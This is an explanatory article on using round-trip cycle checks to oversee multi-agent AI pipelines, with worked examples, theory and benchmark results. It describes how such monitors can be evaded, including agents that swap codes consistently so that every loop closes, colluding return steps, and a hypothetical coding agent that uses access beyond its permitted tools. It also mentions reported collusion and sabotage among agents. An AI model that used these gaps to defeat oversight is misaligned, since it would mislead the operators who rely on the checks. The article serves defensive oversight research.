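# Cycle-consistency checks as an oversight tool for multi-agent AI pipelines

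## Cycle checks and where they sit in a multi-agent pipeline

A cycle-consistency check, or cycle check, tests whether content has kept its meaning after an AI model has worked on it. The check converts the content into another form, converts it back and compares the result with the original. If a contract clause goes from English into German and comes back with a different deadline, at least one of the two translations is wrong. Survey researchers have used the method on questionnaires since the 1960s. It is now useful in chains of AI models, where each model works from text that another model wrote and that often no person has read.

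An *agent* here is a language model that carries out a task, often with tools such as a web browser, and hands its output to another model or a person. The AI company Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Willison in 2025, describes a multi-agent system as several models "autonomously using tools in a loop" and working together. Agents form a *pipeline* when the output of one becomes the input of the next, and each point where content passes between them is a *handoff*. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies a small pipeline in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the task with that answer in view, and a critic reviews the result. Teams can be far larger and need not form a pipeline. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that shared a database and reproduced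 a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### How an error becomes a fact

An agent in the middle of a pipeline usually has only the message it receives. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that standard designs include no procedure for the receiver to confirm that it understood what the sender meant. If the message omits, changes or adds information, the next agent builds on the faulty version.

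Omissions are hard to notice because what remains still looks like a proper message. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately disrupted communication between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Of the failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure, rising to 76.2% when the fault had removed part of a message.

A handoff can keep every topic in a message and still change its meaning. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent notes that a document may not leave the company without a security approval, and that the approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. When the experimenters passed the original requirement on directly, it always survived. After several simulated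 rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handoffs had weakened or lost it, but the final agent chose a forbidden action in only 31.9% of cases. Oversight that checks only the outcome can therefore miss a damaged message.

Additions often build on an earlier error. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a research agent that reports a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst agent computes an 8.3% rise from the wrong number, a writer agent attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and a reviewer agent with no access to the source documents approves the text.

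Ordinary network safeguards do not address this. A checksum confirms that the bits arrived as sent, and a digital signature confirms who sent them, but neither verifies the sender's claims. *PCM* (2026) observes that when one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order, those claims are what the receiver has reason to doubt.

Content is *corrupted* when an agent makes an honest error, such as writing a limit of 50,000 where it meant 5,000. It is *misaligned* when the agent is serving some other aim and raises the limit so that a payment can go through. Both deserve attention, since Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures in experiments on groups of Claude agents, as well as collusion and sabotage. Cycle checks are mainly a tool against corruption, because a harmful plan in clear prose will survive a round trip. The check can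 expose a deliberate change only if it compares the message with a text from before the change and the model doing the comparing is not colluding with the agent that made the change.

### The check in symbols

A *forward step* F turns the original content *s* into F(s), the output under test. A *return step* B is meant to undo this and yields B(F(s)), which has the same form as *s*. A *comparator* then decides whether *s* and B(F(s)) mean the same. A *round trip* is one forward step followed by one return step. *Loop closure* is agreement between the two ends of a path that runs through several agents before returning to its origin.

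*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) writes the comparator as a function sim(s, B(F(s))) with values from 0 to 1, where a perfect model scores 1. To turn this score into a check, an operator picks a threshold and flags every item that scores below it. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty items flagged, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items flagged.

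A mismatch means that something failed, but not necessarily the forward step. The return step may have garbled a correct output, or the comparator may have misjudged two equivalent texts. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which covers translation from English into formal logic, therefore follows each mismatch with a diagnosis, in which a model examines the text at every stage and identifies the stage at fault. It treats agreement as "necessary but not sufficient", since an error in the return step can cancel out an error in the forward step.

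The obvious alternative to a cycle check is a *direct judge*, a model that reads both the source and the output and decides whether they agree, with no round trip. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) object in *claimcheck* that such a judge has already seen what the output should contain. After reading a request to sort a list, for example, it will tend to interpret the specification that follows as describing sorting, even if the specification leaves out part of the job.

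### Where the idea comes from

The procedure began with human translators. For a 1963 survey in Laos, a researcher named Fink could find nobody competent to translate from English into Lao, so Fink had the questionnaire translated from English to Thai to Lao and back by the same route, then revised the English where the returned version differed. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, made the method widely known with a study of 94 bilinguals and ten languages. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, recounts this history to argue that expert translators make the procedure unnecessary. Machine learning researchers later used the idea to train models. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, set up a game between two agents, one for each language, and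 rewarded the translation models when the original sentence could be recovered from its translation. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, did something similar with pictures. They turned a picture of a horse into one of a zebra and back again, and training penalised the difference between the original picture and the final one. A cycle check uses the same kind of difference to accept or reject a finished message.

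### Four forms

*Back-translation* is a round trip between two languages, or between a formal language and plain English. In one example from Amster and colleagues, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the formal specification translated back into English as "all elements except the last one", which showed that it removed the last element instead of the first.

A *paraphrase chain* passes a text through several rewordings in the same language and compares the last with the first. For example, "the meeting has moved to Tuesday at three" might come back as "the meeting is on Tuesday". The chain has no real return step because each version already has the form of the original. Summaries of summaries behave like such a chain. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents worked out rules for themselves and passed them on in notes, and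 most of the loss came when an agent summarised an earlier summary instead of the evidence.

In a *reversible transformation*, the forward step is an edit with a known inverse. Laban and colleagues had models split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merge the files back into one ledger in date order. They excluded edits that merely append new material, since a model could trivially undo those by deleting the addition. Chains of reversible edits can also be used to measure how quickly documents degrade over long workflows.

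In *cross-agent restatement*, the receiving agent puts the sender's message into its own words: "I am to pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros without asking anyone." Air traffic controllers and pilots do much the same by radio. *AgentAsk* (2025) recommends a related check, asking the sender to verify a specific value at the handoff so that a wrong figure does not spread through the pipeline.

### One payment limit, three agents

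Suppose a company's policy lets staff pay supplier invoices of up to 5,000 euros without a manager's approval. A policy agent turns the rule into an instruction, a planning agent turns the instruction into a payment plan, and a payment agent turns the plan into standing orders for the bank's system. At one of these steps, the limit changes from 5,000 to 50,000 euros.

An operator can put a cycle check at every handoff, where a separate model rebuilds the sending agent's input from its output. Or the operator can run a single check around the whole pipeline, rebuilding the policy from the final orders. The table gives the results for four versions of the mistake, assuming that every return step and comparator works perfectly.

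| Where the limit changes | Policy agent's handoff | Planning agent's handoff | Payment agent's handoff | Single loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy agent writes 50,000 | flag | match | match | flag |
| Planning agent writes 50,000 | match | flag | match | flag |
| Payment agent writes 50,000 | match | match | flag | flag |
| Planning agent writes 50,000, payment agent restores 5,000 | match | flag | flag | match |

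Each handoff check covers only one agent's work, so a flag also identifies the agent that made the error. If the planning agent makes the error, the check after the payment agent compares 50,000 with 50,000 and raises no alarm. The single loop needs only one return step and one comparison, but its alarm comes at the end and does not identify the agent at fault. It also misses the fourth case, in which a later agent repairs an earlier error. Barrak counts such repairs, as well as cases in which a later agent spoils a correct answer. The repaired orders are safe to execute, but a plan with the wrong limit remains on file for anyone who uses it next.

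The loop's starting point matters as much as its length. If the loop starts from the policy agent's instruction instead of the policy, the check compares everything else against an instruction that already contains any error the policy agent made, and the single loop's result in the first row of the table changes from a flag to a match. Only a separate check at the policy agent's handoff would still catch the error.

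Restatement covers a different step, testing whether each agent has read its input correctly. It can miss errors an agent makes when writing its output. For example, the planning agent may correctly repeat "up to 5,000 euros" but then type 50,000 into the plan. The payment agent will repeat "up to 50,000 euros", so both restatements will match the messages the agents received.

All this assumes that the limit can still be recovered from the pipeline's final output. If that output records only that the company paid a supplier 32,000 euros, no return step can reconstruct the limit from it. Singh and Pawar measured this kind of loss in a four-agent financial pipeline with 346 planted numerical errors. A program that compared figures with reference data could detect 91.9% of the errors after the first agent and 67.1% after the last. In another experiment, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final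 report with checks at every handoff, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end.

That second comparison is somewhat biased toward the handoff checks, because they passed corrections on to later agents, while the check at the end had no later agent to correct anything. The handoff checks were also not cycle checks, since they relied on reference data that a round trip does not have. The case for checking early, before the original figure is worked into arithmetic and prose, still applies to cycle checks. The first of the three handoff checks caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught only 76.9%.

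### Who performs the return step

The model that did the forward step can also do the return step, or the return step can go to another model, the receiving agent or a person. Laban and colleagues used one model for both directions, in separate sessions, because they wanted to measure that model. For oversight, this is a weakness because two runs of one model are likely to share many habits. Brislin had already recognised the problem among human translators. Two people who habitually treat "amigo" and "friend" as equivalents will produce a perfect match whether or not the words mean the same.

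A cycle check can also fail because its return step is too weak or too capable. A weak return step garbles sound content and causes false alarms. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *CCQA*, wanted small language models to check answers by rebuilding the question from the solution, but found them poor at it and trained a separate small model for that job. A very capable return step can hide errors. Coulthard reports Brislin's warning that a back-translator might make sense of a bad translation and so conceal how bad it was.

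### Whether the return step is blind

A *blind return step* is one done by a model that has not seen the original. Brislin asked for this in 1970, and in the translation game of Xia and colleagues the second agent never sees the first agent's message. Blinding is needed because a model that knows the limit should be 5,000 may write 5,000 even if the plan gives a different number or none.

Amster and colleagues measured how much it helps, when checking formal specifications, to hide the original requirement from the model that writes the back-translation. Their score averages the share of faithful specifications that the tool accepts and the share of defective ones that it rejects. Letting the model read the requirement lowered the score modestly, by 0.8 to 3.0 points depending on the formal language. Showing the comparator the specification alongside its back-translation also lowered the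 score, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

Blindness is easy to lose by accident in a working pipeline. Agents may share a memory or a project folder, and even a file name can give too much away. In early runs of claimcheck, the names of test items could reveal how the researchers had constructed the items. Later prompts leave the names out.

### What compares the texts

The comparator may be a program, a similarity score or a model. Similarity scores take little compute and suit many tasks. Kim and Yoon combine word overlap (weight 0.4) with closeness in a numerical representation of meaning (weight 0.6). Such a score can help to choose the best of several candidate answers, but it may not reliably enforce a payment limit, because "Pay invoices up to 5,000 euros" and "pay invoices up to 50,000 euros" differ by only one zero.

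Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe program extracts ingredients, steps and tips, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score heavily, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not lower it. Generic measures, including a language model as judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these purpose-built scores. Because this figure treats the purpose-built scores as the standard, it is better evidence that the two kinds of score disagree than of which is right, though the butter example suggests that the generic measures are at fault. Programs of this sort need content with a predictable structure, which a payment limit has but a page of advice from one agent to another mostly lacks.

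For free text, the comparator is usually another model, and its judgments depend heavily on its instructions. Amster and colleagues gave their comparator a list of rewrites that preserve a specification's meaning and the kinds of mismatch to look for, then asked it whether the two texts express the same guarantee. An earlier version of the prompt had told the model to be strict and to prefer flagging a mismatch.

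When a message carries a rule, the check needs to test whether the returned text still presents the rule as binding, as well as whether it keeps the content. A comparator that asks only whether the text still mentions a missing approval would pass a handoff that called the approval a formality. Sun and colleagues break a blocking requirement into four parts: the order to stop, the condition that lifts it, the person who can grant approval, and what the agent may do in the meantime. When they restored all four parts to damaged handoffs, the next agent recognised the block in 99.2% of cases. When they restored everything except the order to stop, it recognised the block in 40.6%.

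## Theory: what a closed loop proves and what it leaves open

Suppose the return step B is blind, the comparator makes no mistakes, and every message s that an operator tests comes back unchanged, so B(F(s)) = s. This proves that the forward step F kept the tested messages distinct, but leaves open whether any of its outputs means what it should.

### What a match proves

If the forward step gave two different messages the same output, the return step would receive the same text in both cases and could recover both messages only by luck. So if both messages come back, their outputs must have differed. Mathematicians call a function that gives different inputs different outputs *injective*, or one-to-one.

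Many useless transformations are one-to-one, such as copying a text or replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. If a translation agent passes on the English text unchanged and the return step also changes nothing, the texts match perfectly even though nothing was translated. To guard against this, Laban and colleagues had a model judge whether each of 12,409 editing steps had attempted the edit. It classed 93.8% as full or partial attempts. The partial attempts remain a problem because a partial edit is usually easier to undo than a full one.

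The same limit applies to a model's answers in different languages. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compare a model's direct answers to a question with those it gives when a translator puts the question into a second language and translates the answers back. They count the model as consistent if both routes give nearly the same distribution of answers, and they call this an "internal coherence property" of the model. A model can meet this definition and still be wrong, for example by naming Sydney as the capital of Australia in both languages.

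A match shows only that the forward and return steps agree, unless the operator has good reason to trust the return step. If B interprets every output as the intended recipient should, then B(F(s)) = s means that F(s) expresses s. The operator can gather separate evidence that B does this, for example by testing the return model on German contracts that lawyers have already translated.

### The relabelling argument

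Let p be any change to the outputs that one can undo, and let p⁻¹ be the change that undoes it. Replace the forward step with p∘F, which means "do F, then apply p". Replace the return step with B∘p⁻¹, which means "undo p, then do B". The new round trip is

B(p⁻¹(p(F(s)))) = B(F(s)) = s.

The loop closes exactly as before, whatever p has done to the meaning of the output.

For example, one agent turns a manager's decision on an invoice into a code for the payment system, and a second agent turns the code back into a sentence for the consistency check. Both agents swap the codes for "approve" and "reject".

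| Manager's decision | Code from the first agent | Decision from the second agent | Effect in the payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | REJECT | approve | a valid invoice goes unpaid |
| reject | APPROVE | reject | an invalid invoice gets paid |

Every round trip matches even though every payment decision is wrong, because both agents have the codes reversed. If only the first agent had them reversed, every round trip would fail and the check would flag the error.

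The problem is well known from image translators that turn horses into zebras. Zhu and colleagues introduced their cycle requirement because a network that has learned only to produce realistic zebras could pair horses with zebras in any arrangement. The requirement excludes arrangements that lose information. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proved that many others remain, even though the training objective also requires each kind of output to appear with the right frequency. Rearranging the inputs of any perfect solution in a way that preserves the frequencies gives another perfect solution, and any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement. If a payment system has four equally common codes, 24 pairs of agents satisfy the objective perfectly, but only one pair uses the codes correctly.

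Counting how often each decision appears is a simple extra check. If managers approve 90% of invoices, an agent with reversed codes will send out 90% rejections, and the count will expose the error. The check fails when approvals and rejections are equally common, because reversing them leaves the counts unchanged.

Moriakov and colleagues also found that networks can learn unwanted rearrangements in practice, even when translating a set of images into itself, where the right answer is to leave each image unchanged. Language models are less likely to make this mistake with everyday words, because general training on English ties a word like "approve" to its usual meaning. The risk is higher for status codes, private abbreviations and the order of fields in a record, which have weaker ties to anything outside the pipeline. It also grows when developers train both ends of the loop together.

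A similar obstacle arises when models judge claims without a round trip. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If a model accepts both claims, an operator can tell, without doing any arithmetic, that it has made an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the operator sees the same verdicts that two correct models would give if the false claim were true. The operator therefore cannot measure how often this happens from any number of unlabelled verdicts without assuming something about which claims are true.

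### Cycle consistency as a limit on lost information

A one-to-one function loses nothing, but real handoffs often lose a little. *Conditional entropy* measures how much. Write S for the original message and T for the output. The conditional entropy H(S|T) is the average uncertainty about S that remains for someone who has read T:

H(S|T) = −E[log P(S|T)],

where E is the average over messages. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a policy is equally likely to contain any of eight payment limits and the handoff leaves the limit out, three bits are missing. The entropy is zero exactly when T determines S.

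Computing H(S|T) directly would require the true probability of every possible original, which nobody has. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *ALICE*, showed that the return step supplies a usable substitute. Let B(s|t) be the probability that the return step gives to original s after reading output t. The average of −log B(S|T) is the *cycle loss*, and

H(S|T) = cycle loss − D, so H(S|T) ≤ cycle loss.

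Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the return step's probabilities are from the true ones. D is never negative, so the cycle loss is an upper bound on the missing information.

Suppose the return step always gives the right payment limit a probability of 0.9. The cycle loss is then 0.15 bits, and the output has lost at most that much information about the limit, so a low loss is good evidence that the information survived. A high loss is harder to interpret. If the right limit gets a probability of only 0.25, the loss is two bits. The output may lack two bits of information about the limit, or it may state the limit in full while the return step reads it badly.

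The formula also explains why the return step must be blind to the original. If it can read both the original and the output, its score bounds only the uncertainty that remains given both, which is zero even when the output is a blank page. The bound also applies only to the average loss, so a small bound doesn't rule out a large loss in a single handoff. If one handoff in a thousand loses ten bits and the others lose none, the average loss is 0.01 bits, although the one bad handoff may have changed a payment limit.

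Relabelling leaves the entropy unchanged, because someone who knows the reversed code knows as much as someone who knows the correct one. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two possible inputs and two possible outputs. In the payment example, let δ be the probability that an agent uses the right code, and suppose the return step reads codes with the same reliability. If approvals and rejections are equally common, the results are as follows.

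| Probability of the right code (δ) | Chance that the decision comes back unchanged | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.0 | 100% | 0 bits |

A pair of agents that is wrong nine times in ten scores the same as a pair that is right nine times in ten. Li and colleagues conclude that choosing between the two perfect solutions requires paired examples, which are inputs matched with outputs known to be correct. One such example is enough here. If a system has k codes and the agents use them one-to-one, k − 1 verified examples are enough.

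### When a forward error surfaces

An operator wants to know whether a particular mistake will show up as a mismatch. Laban and colleagues give two conditions for this in an appendix to their study of document editing. The return step must not repair the error by producing the same text it would have produced from a correct output. It also must not cancel the error by making the opposite mistake.

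A return step that repairs errors and one that cancels them look the same in a single round trip, but they treat correct outputs differently. The one that repairs errors also handles a correct output properly. The one that cancels an error turns the correct output into something wrong, as the second payment agent does when it reads a proper APPROVE code as a rejection. Testing the return step on known-good outputs can therefore expose cancellation, but repair can be detected only by testing it on an output with a known error.

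Laban and colleagues argue that cancellation should be rare because language models vary from run to run and do not make systematically opposite mistakes. They also report that they consistently found real loss or corruption in the low-scoring documents they inspected. This supports trusting low scores but provides little evidence about hidden errors, which would be found among high-scoring documents.

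*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) shows how strong repair can be. Oksanen planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, had a small language model translate the manuals back into English, and used an automatic rule to check whether each error was visible in the English text. Before any special training, 87% of the errors in numbers, units, opposite words, obligations and negations remained visible. After Oksanen trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, the figure fell to 67%. For weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", it fell from 94% to 30%.

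The change came from the training, in which each English sentence was the correct answer for about 20 translations in different languages, so the model learned to produce the manufacturer's standard sentences. The share of its back-translations that copied the official English text word for word rose from 1.3% to 21.1%. Standard translation-quality scores also rose, so a developer who chose a return model by those scores would have picked the one that concealed more errors. The study covers one small model and one manufacturer, but the mechanism is general. A return model that has learned what a document normally says can more easily restore text that the forward step got wrong.

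Repair can also hide faults of style. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) notes that awkward phrasing or the wrong level of formality may disappear on the way back, but it found current models largely robust to such problems. Hiding the original from the back-translator is not enough to prevent repair. Oksanen's back-translator never saw the English original, but it had learned the likely original in training.

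### Why models with shared training may hide errors

Errors cancel out when the two steps make matching mistakes, like the translators in Brislin's example who both treat "amigo" and "friend" as equivalents. Independent mistakes would rarely match. Suppose the forward step gets 10% of difficult words wrong, the return step also gets 10% wrong, and each word has 20 equally likely wrong readings. The chance that both err and the second error undoes the first is 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 20, or 0.05%. If both steps learned the same wrong meanings from the same sources, this chance could be as high as 10%.

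*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they share a developer or underlying architecture or are similar in size. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so using better models for both steps may reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning methods and architectures are among the causes. The correlations are probably lower on other tasks, because in forecasting a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

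Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have a 10% error rate and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on about 1% of claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 3.7%.

The formula helps explain why pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors in the same study, which covered 15 open-weight models. Under one way of reading judgments from the models' internal activity, such pairing lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under a second way of reading the judgments, the rate did not fall at all. Much of the shared error came from the term p₁p₂, which depends only on accuracy.

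Using a different model family for the return step may help a cycle check more than it helps a pair of judges. Two judges who are both wrong about a yes-or-no claim automatically agree, whereas two translation errors cancel only if they match in content. Coincidence therefore explains less of the overlap between translation errors, and more of it comes from shared training, which a change of family could reduce. This is an inference from the arithmetic and would need testing on actual round trips. It also applies only to cancellation, since a return model from another family can still repair errors if it can infer what the document should say.

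### Locating a fault with overlapping loops

A single failed loop does not identify the agent at fault, but if the agents also exchange messages along other routes, the pattern of failed loops can locate the error. The mathematics comes from *group synchronization*, which engineers use, for example, to work out the orientations of cameras by comparing their pictures two at a time. A *group* is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as rotations or reorderings of a list.

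Give each agent i a convention g_i for writing its decisions. The link between agents i and j should convert j's convention into i's, so the correct link is g_ij = g_i·g_j⁻¹. Around a triangle of three agents, the links multiply to

g_ij·g_jk·g_ki = g_i·g_j⁻¹·g_j·g_k⁻¹·g_k·g_i⁻¹ = identity,

where the identity is the operation that changes nothing. For approvals and rejections, a link can have the value +1 if it keeps the two decisions as they are and −1 if it swaps them. A loop passes when its links multiply to +1.

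Now take four agents, A, B, C and D, where B no longer denotes the return step. They have six links and form four triangles. Suppose all the links should be +1 but exactly one is −1.

| Bad link | ABC | ABD | ACD | BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AC | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| AD | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| BC | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| BD | pass | fail | pass | fail |
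| CD | pass | pass | fail | fail |

If just AB is bad, only loops ABC and ABD fail, and AB is the one link they share. Every row of the table is different, so the pattern of failures always identifies a single bad link.

Two faulty links can produce the same failures as one. If AC and AD both swap the decisions, the swaps cancel in triangle ACD, and only ABC and ABD fail, as they would if AB alone were faulty. An operator who blames AB is assuming that one fault is more likely than two. That is reasonable when faults are independent, but AC and AD both involve agent A, which may have caused both faults.

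If agent A reverses the codes in all its exchanges, AB, AC and AD all become −1. Every triangle that includes A contains two of these links, so the swaps cancel, and BCD does not involve A. All four triangles pass even though half the links are wrong. The relabelling argument applies to any network in the same way. If each agent i has any convention h_i and every link is set to h_i·h_j⁻¹, each h_j⁻¹ cancels with the h_j in the next link, so every loop multiplies to the identity. Lerman and Shi (2019), in *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing*, also prove the converse for connected networks, that if every loop multiplies to the identity, the links must have this form.

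A complete set of correct links determines the agents' conventions only relative to one another. If every agent reverses its codes in the same way, the exchanges between them don't change, and every link keeps its correct value of +1. Determining the conventions relative to the payment system requires at least one comparison with that system.

### How much corruption the method tolerates

Real networks may contain several bad links, and Lerman and Shi developed an algorithm called *cycle-edge message passing* to find them. It estimates how corrupt each link is on a scale from 0 to 1. Each estimate starts as the average error of all the triangles that contain the link. The algorithm then recalculates this average repeatedly, each time favoring more strongly the triangles whose other two links look sound.

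In the four-agent example where AB is the bad link, the starting estimate is 1 for AB and 0 for CD. The other four links start at 0.5 because each belongs to one failed triangle and one sound one. One update with a moderately strict weighting (a setting of 2 in the paper's exponential formula) lowers these four estimates to 0.12. A second update, with the setting doubled to 4, lowers them to 0.02, while AB stays at 1.

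The guarantee depends on how the bad links are arranged. Each link has some share of its triangles in which at least one of the other two links is bad, and λ is the largest such share in the network. If λ is below 1/4, one version of the algorithm produces estimates that converge to the exact corruption level of every link, with the error shrinking by a constant factor at each step. The version with exponential weights, used in the example above, needs λ below 1/5. Both guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the bad links and their values, as long as the sound links are free of noise.

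These limits are strict for a small team. With four agents and one bad link, λ is 1/2, so the guarantee does not cover the example, although the algorithm solves it. In a fully connected team of n agents with one bad link, λ is 1/(n − 2), so the first version's guarantee applies only with seven or more agents, and the exponential version's only with eight or more. Adding agents does not help against an agent that reverses its codes on all its links. Every triangle containing one of those links contains another, so λ is 1 at any team size.

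Random faults are much easier to handle because they seldom agree with one another, whereas sound links always do. Lerman and Shi prove that if links fail independently and take random values, the algorithm succeeds with high probability at any failure rate below 100%, given enough agents. But agents built on one model may all misread the same phrase in the same way, and this result would not cover those errors.

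The theory also fits conversions between codes, column orders and similar conventions better than it fits handoffs in ordinary prose. Those conversions behave like a group because one can combine and undo them exactly, whereas each rewording of prose makes small changes, some of them irreversible. Lerman and Shi allow for small errors on the sound links, but these errors can grow in the estimates. When λ is 0.2, as in a team of seven with one bad link, the best error limit for the first version of the algorithm is ten times the size of the small errors.

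### When a sound handoff fails the check

A weak return step can cause false alarms. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that has models translate 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back, lists this problem among the limits of its method. A model may write Estonian well but read it badly, and the round-trip score mixes the two abilities. In the entropy formula, the divergence D is then large even though little information is missing.

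Oksanen measured false alarms on edits that kept the meaning, such as replacing a decimal point with a decimal comma. The check flagged 25.9% of these edits with the untrained back-translator and 32.2% with the trained one, so the training that concealed real errors also produced more false alarms. Some of these alarms may have come from the comparator, a set of rules that flagged any difference in numbers, units or certain kinds of wording.

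The other cause is a task that is meant to lose information. A good summary of a 20-page report leaves out most of its details, and many different reports could have the same good summary. The forward step should not be one-to-one, so even a perfect return step cannot rebuild the report. A check that requires the full original will flag every good summary and pass only those that include too much detail.

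Laban and colleagues excluded deletion and lossy compression from their benchmark, as well as open-ended requests such as making a recipe more appealing, where many results would be acceptable. They could still include some edits that would otherwise lose information by having the model record it. For example, reordering the sections of a document becomes reversible if the model saves the original order in a separate file.

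For a summary, the operator can compare just the facts that must survive, such as the decision, the amount and the deadline. If q is the rule that extracts those facts, the check requires q(B(F(s))) = q(s). It covers only what someone thought to include in q. Running the loop the other way, by expanding a summary into a report and then summarising that report, avoids the problem of missing details. But that loop never uses the real report, so a false summary can pass as easily as a true one.

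Software design raises a similar difficulty, because code rarely records the reasons behind it. In *Position*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) propose a system that converts design commitments into code and then recovers them from the code. For each round trip, they recommend reporting how far the recovered commitments differ from the originals and how much of the design is observable in the code. An operator can then treat a missing commitment as unknown instead of counting it as an error.

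### Four blind spots

Better return steps and comparators can reduce false alarms. Four kinds of error can remain even when every loop closes.

A closed loop can miss a misreading that all the agents share. Suppose a manager writes that an invoice is due "next Friday", meaning the Friday of the following week, and every agent takes it to mean the coming Friday. The planning agent schedules the payment for that date, and the return step turns the date back into "next Friday". The returned text matches the original, but the payment goes out a week early. A different model might have read the phrase correctly, and asking the manager for the date would show which Friday was meant.

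The agents may use a consistent relabelling, as the two payment agents did with their reversed codes. In this case, each agent may have understood the manager perfectly, and the fault lies in how they store or send the decision. More loops through the same agents will not expose the fault, but a single test payment with a known correct result will if it uses one of the affected codes.

A round-trip check can't detect that a message was false or harmful before it entered the loop. If a fraudster writes that a supplier has changed its bank account, a reliable pipeline will pass the new account number from agent to agent unchanged. The check only compares the returned message with the original, so the operator has to compare the message with something else, such as the supplier's own records. Wang and colleagues also find that in software a low round-trip difference shows internal consistency,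 while establishing correctness requires separate rules and policy checks.

Finally, an agent may restate an instruction correctly and then not follow it, like the planning agent that repeats the limit of 5,000 euros and then types 50,000. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical project whose rules allow each agent only the tools its current task requires. A coding agent adds a new connection using a password that gives access to the whole workspace. The tests pass because the simulated environment authorises every tool. The agent could have restated the access rule correctly beforehand, so only comparing the finished code with the rule would reveal the breach.

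## Experiments with planted errors

To measure a check's detection and false-alarm rates, researchers need items whose faults they already know. They usually take sound items, deliberately damage some and record which ones the check flags. Most such experiments on cycle checks use English requirements and the formal specifications that models write from them. A *specification* states exactly what a program must do or what a theorem claims, in a language that a computer can check. A verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the English requirement. If a specification for sorting a list demands only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

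Such gaps are common. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark whose creators reviewed their own specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated from the task. Published experiments give conflicting results on whether a round trip finds these faults better than a direct judge, which needs only one model call.

### The claimcheck benchmark

The largest of the experiments, published in October 2026, tests a tool called claimcheck. Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and a specification. Of these, 1,854 are sound and 1,380 are faulty. The 362 pairs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, come from small textbook programs. The rest are competition mathematics problems stated in Lean (1,296 pairs), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656), three languages for writing proofs that a computer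 can check.

The benchmark includes three faulty versions of a Dafny program that swaps two integers. The first changes the requirement to "Assign the second integer to the first integer" but keeps the original specification. The second narrows the specification to cases where the first number is zero. In the third, the specification has the program return both numbers unchanged. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs still pass Dafny's verifier. For the mathematics problems, the faults come from fixed rules, such as negating the statement or turning "for every" into "there exists". The Lean set also has statements with a shifted number or a loosened inequality.

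If every edited item is faulty and every untouched item is sound, a judge can score well by detecting edits, without understanding either text. The benchmark therefore includes 1,029 *controls*, which are sound pairs whose specification has been reworded without changing its meaning. In the swap program, a control merges two guarantees into one clause. In the mathematics problems, controls add a double negation or a condition that is always true. Dafny and Lean proved each rewrite in their languages equivalent to the original, and the rewrites in Isabelle and Rocq follow rules that hold for any statement. A judge that rejected every edited specification would wrongly reject more than half of the sound pairs.

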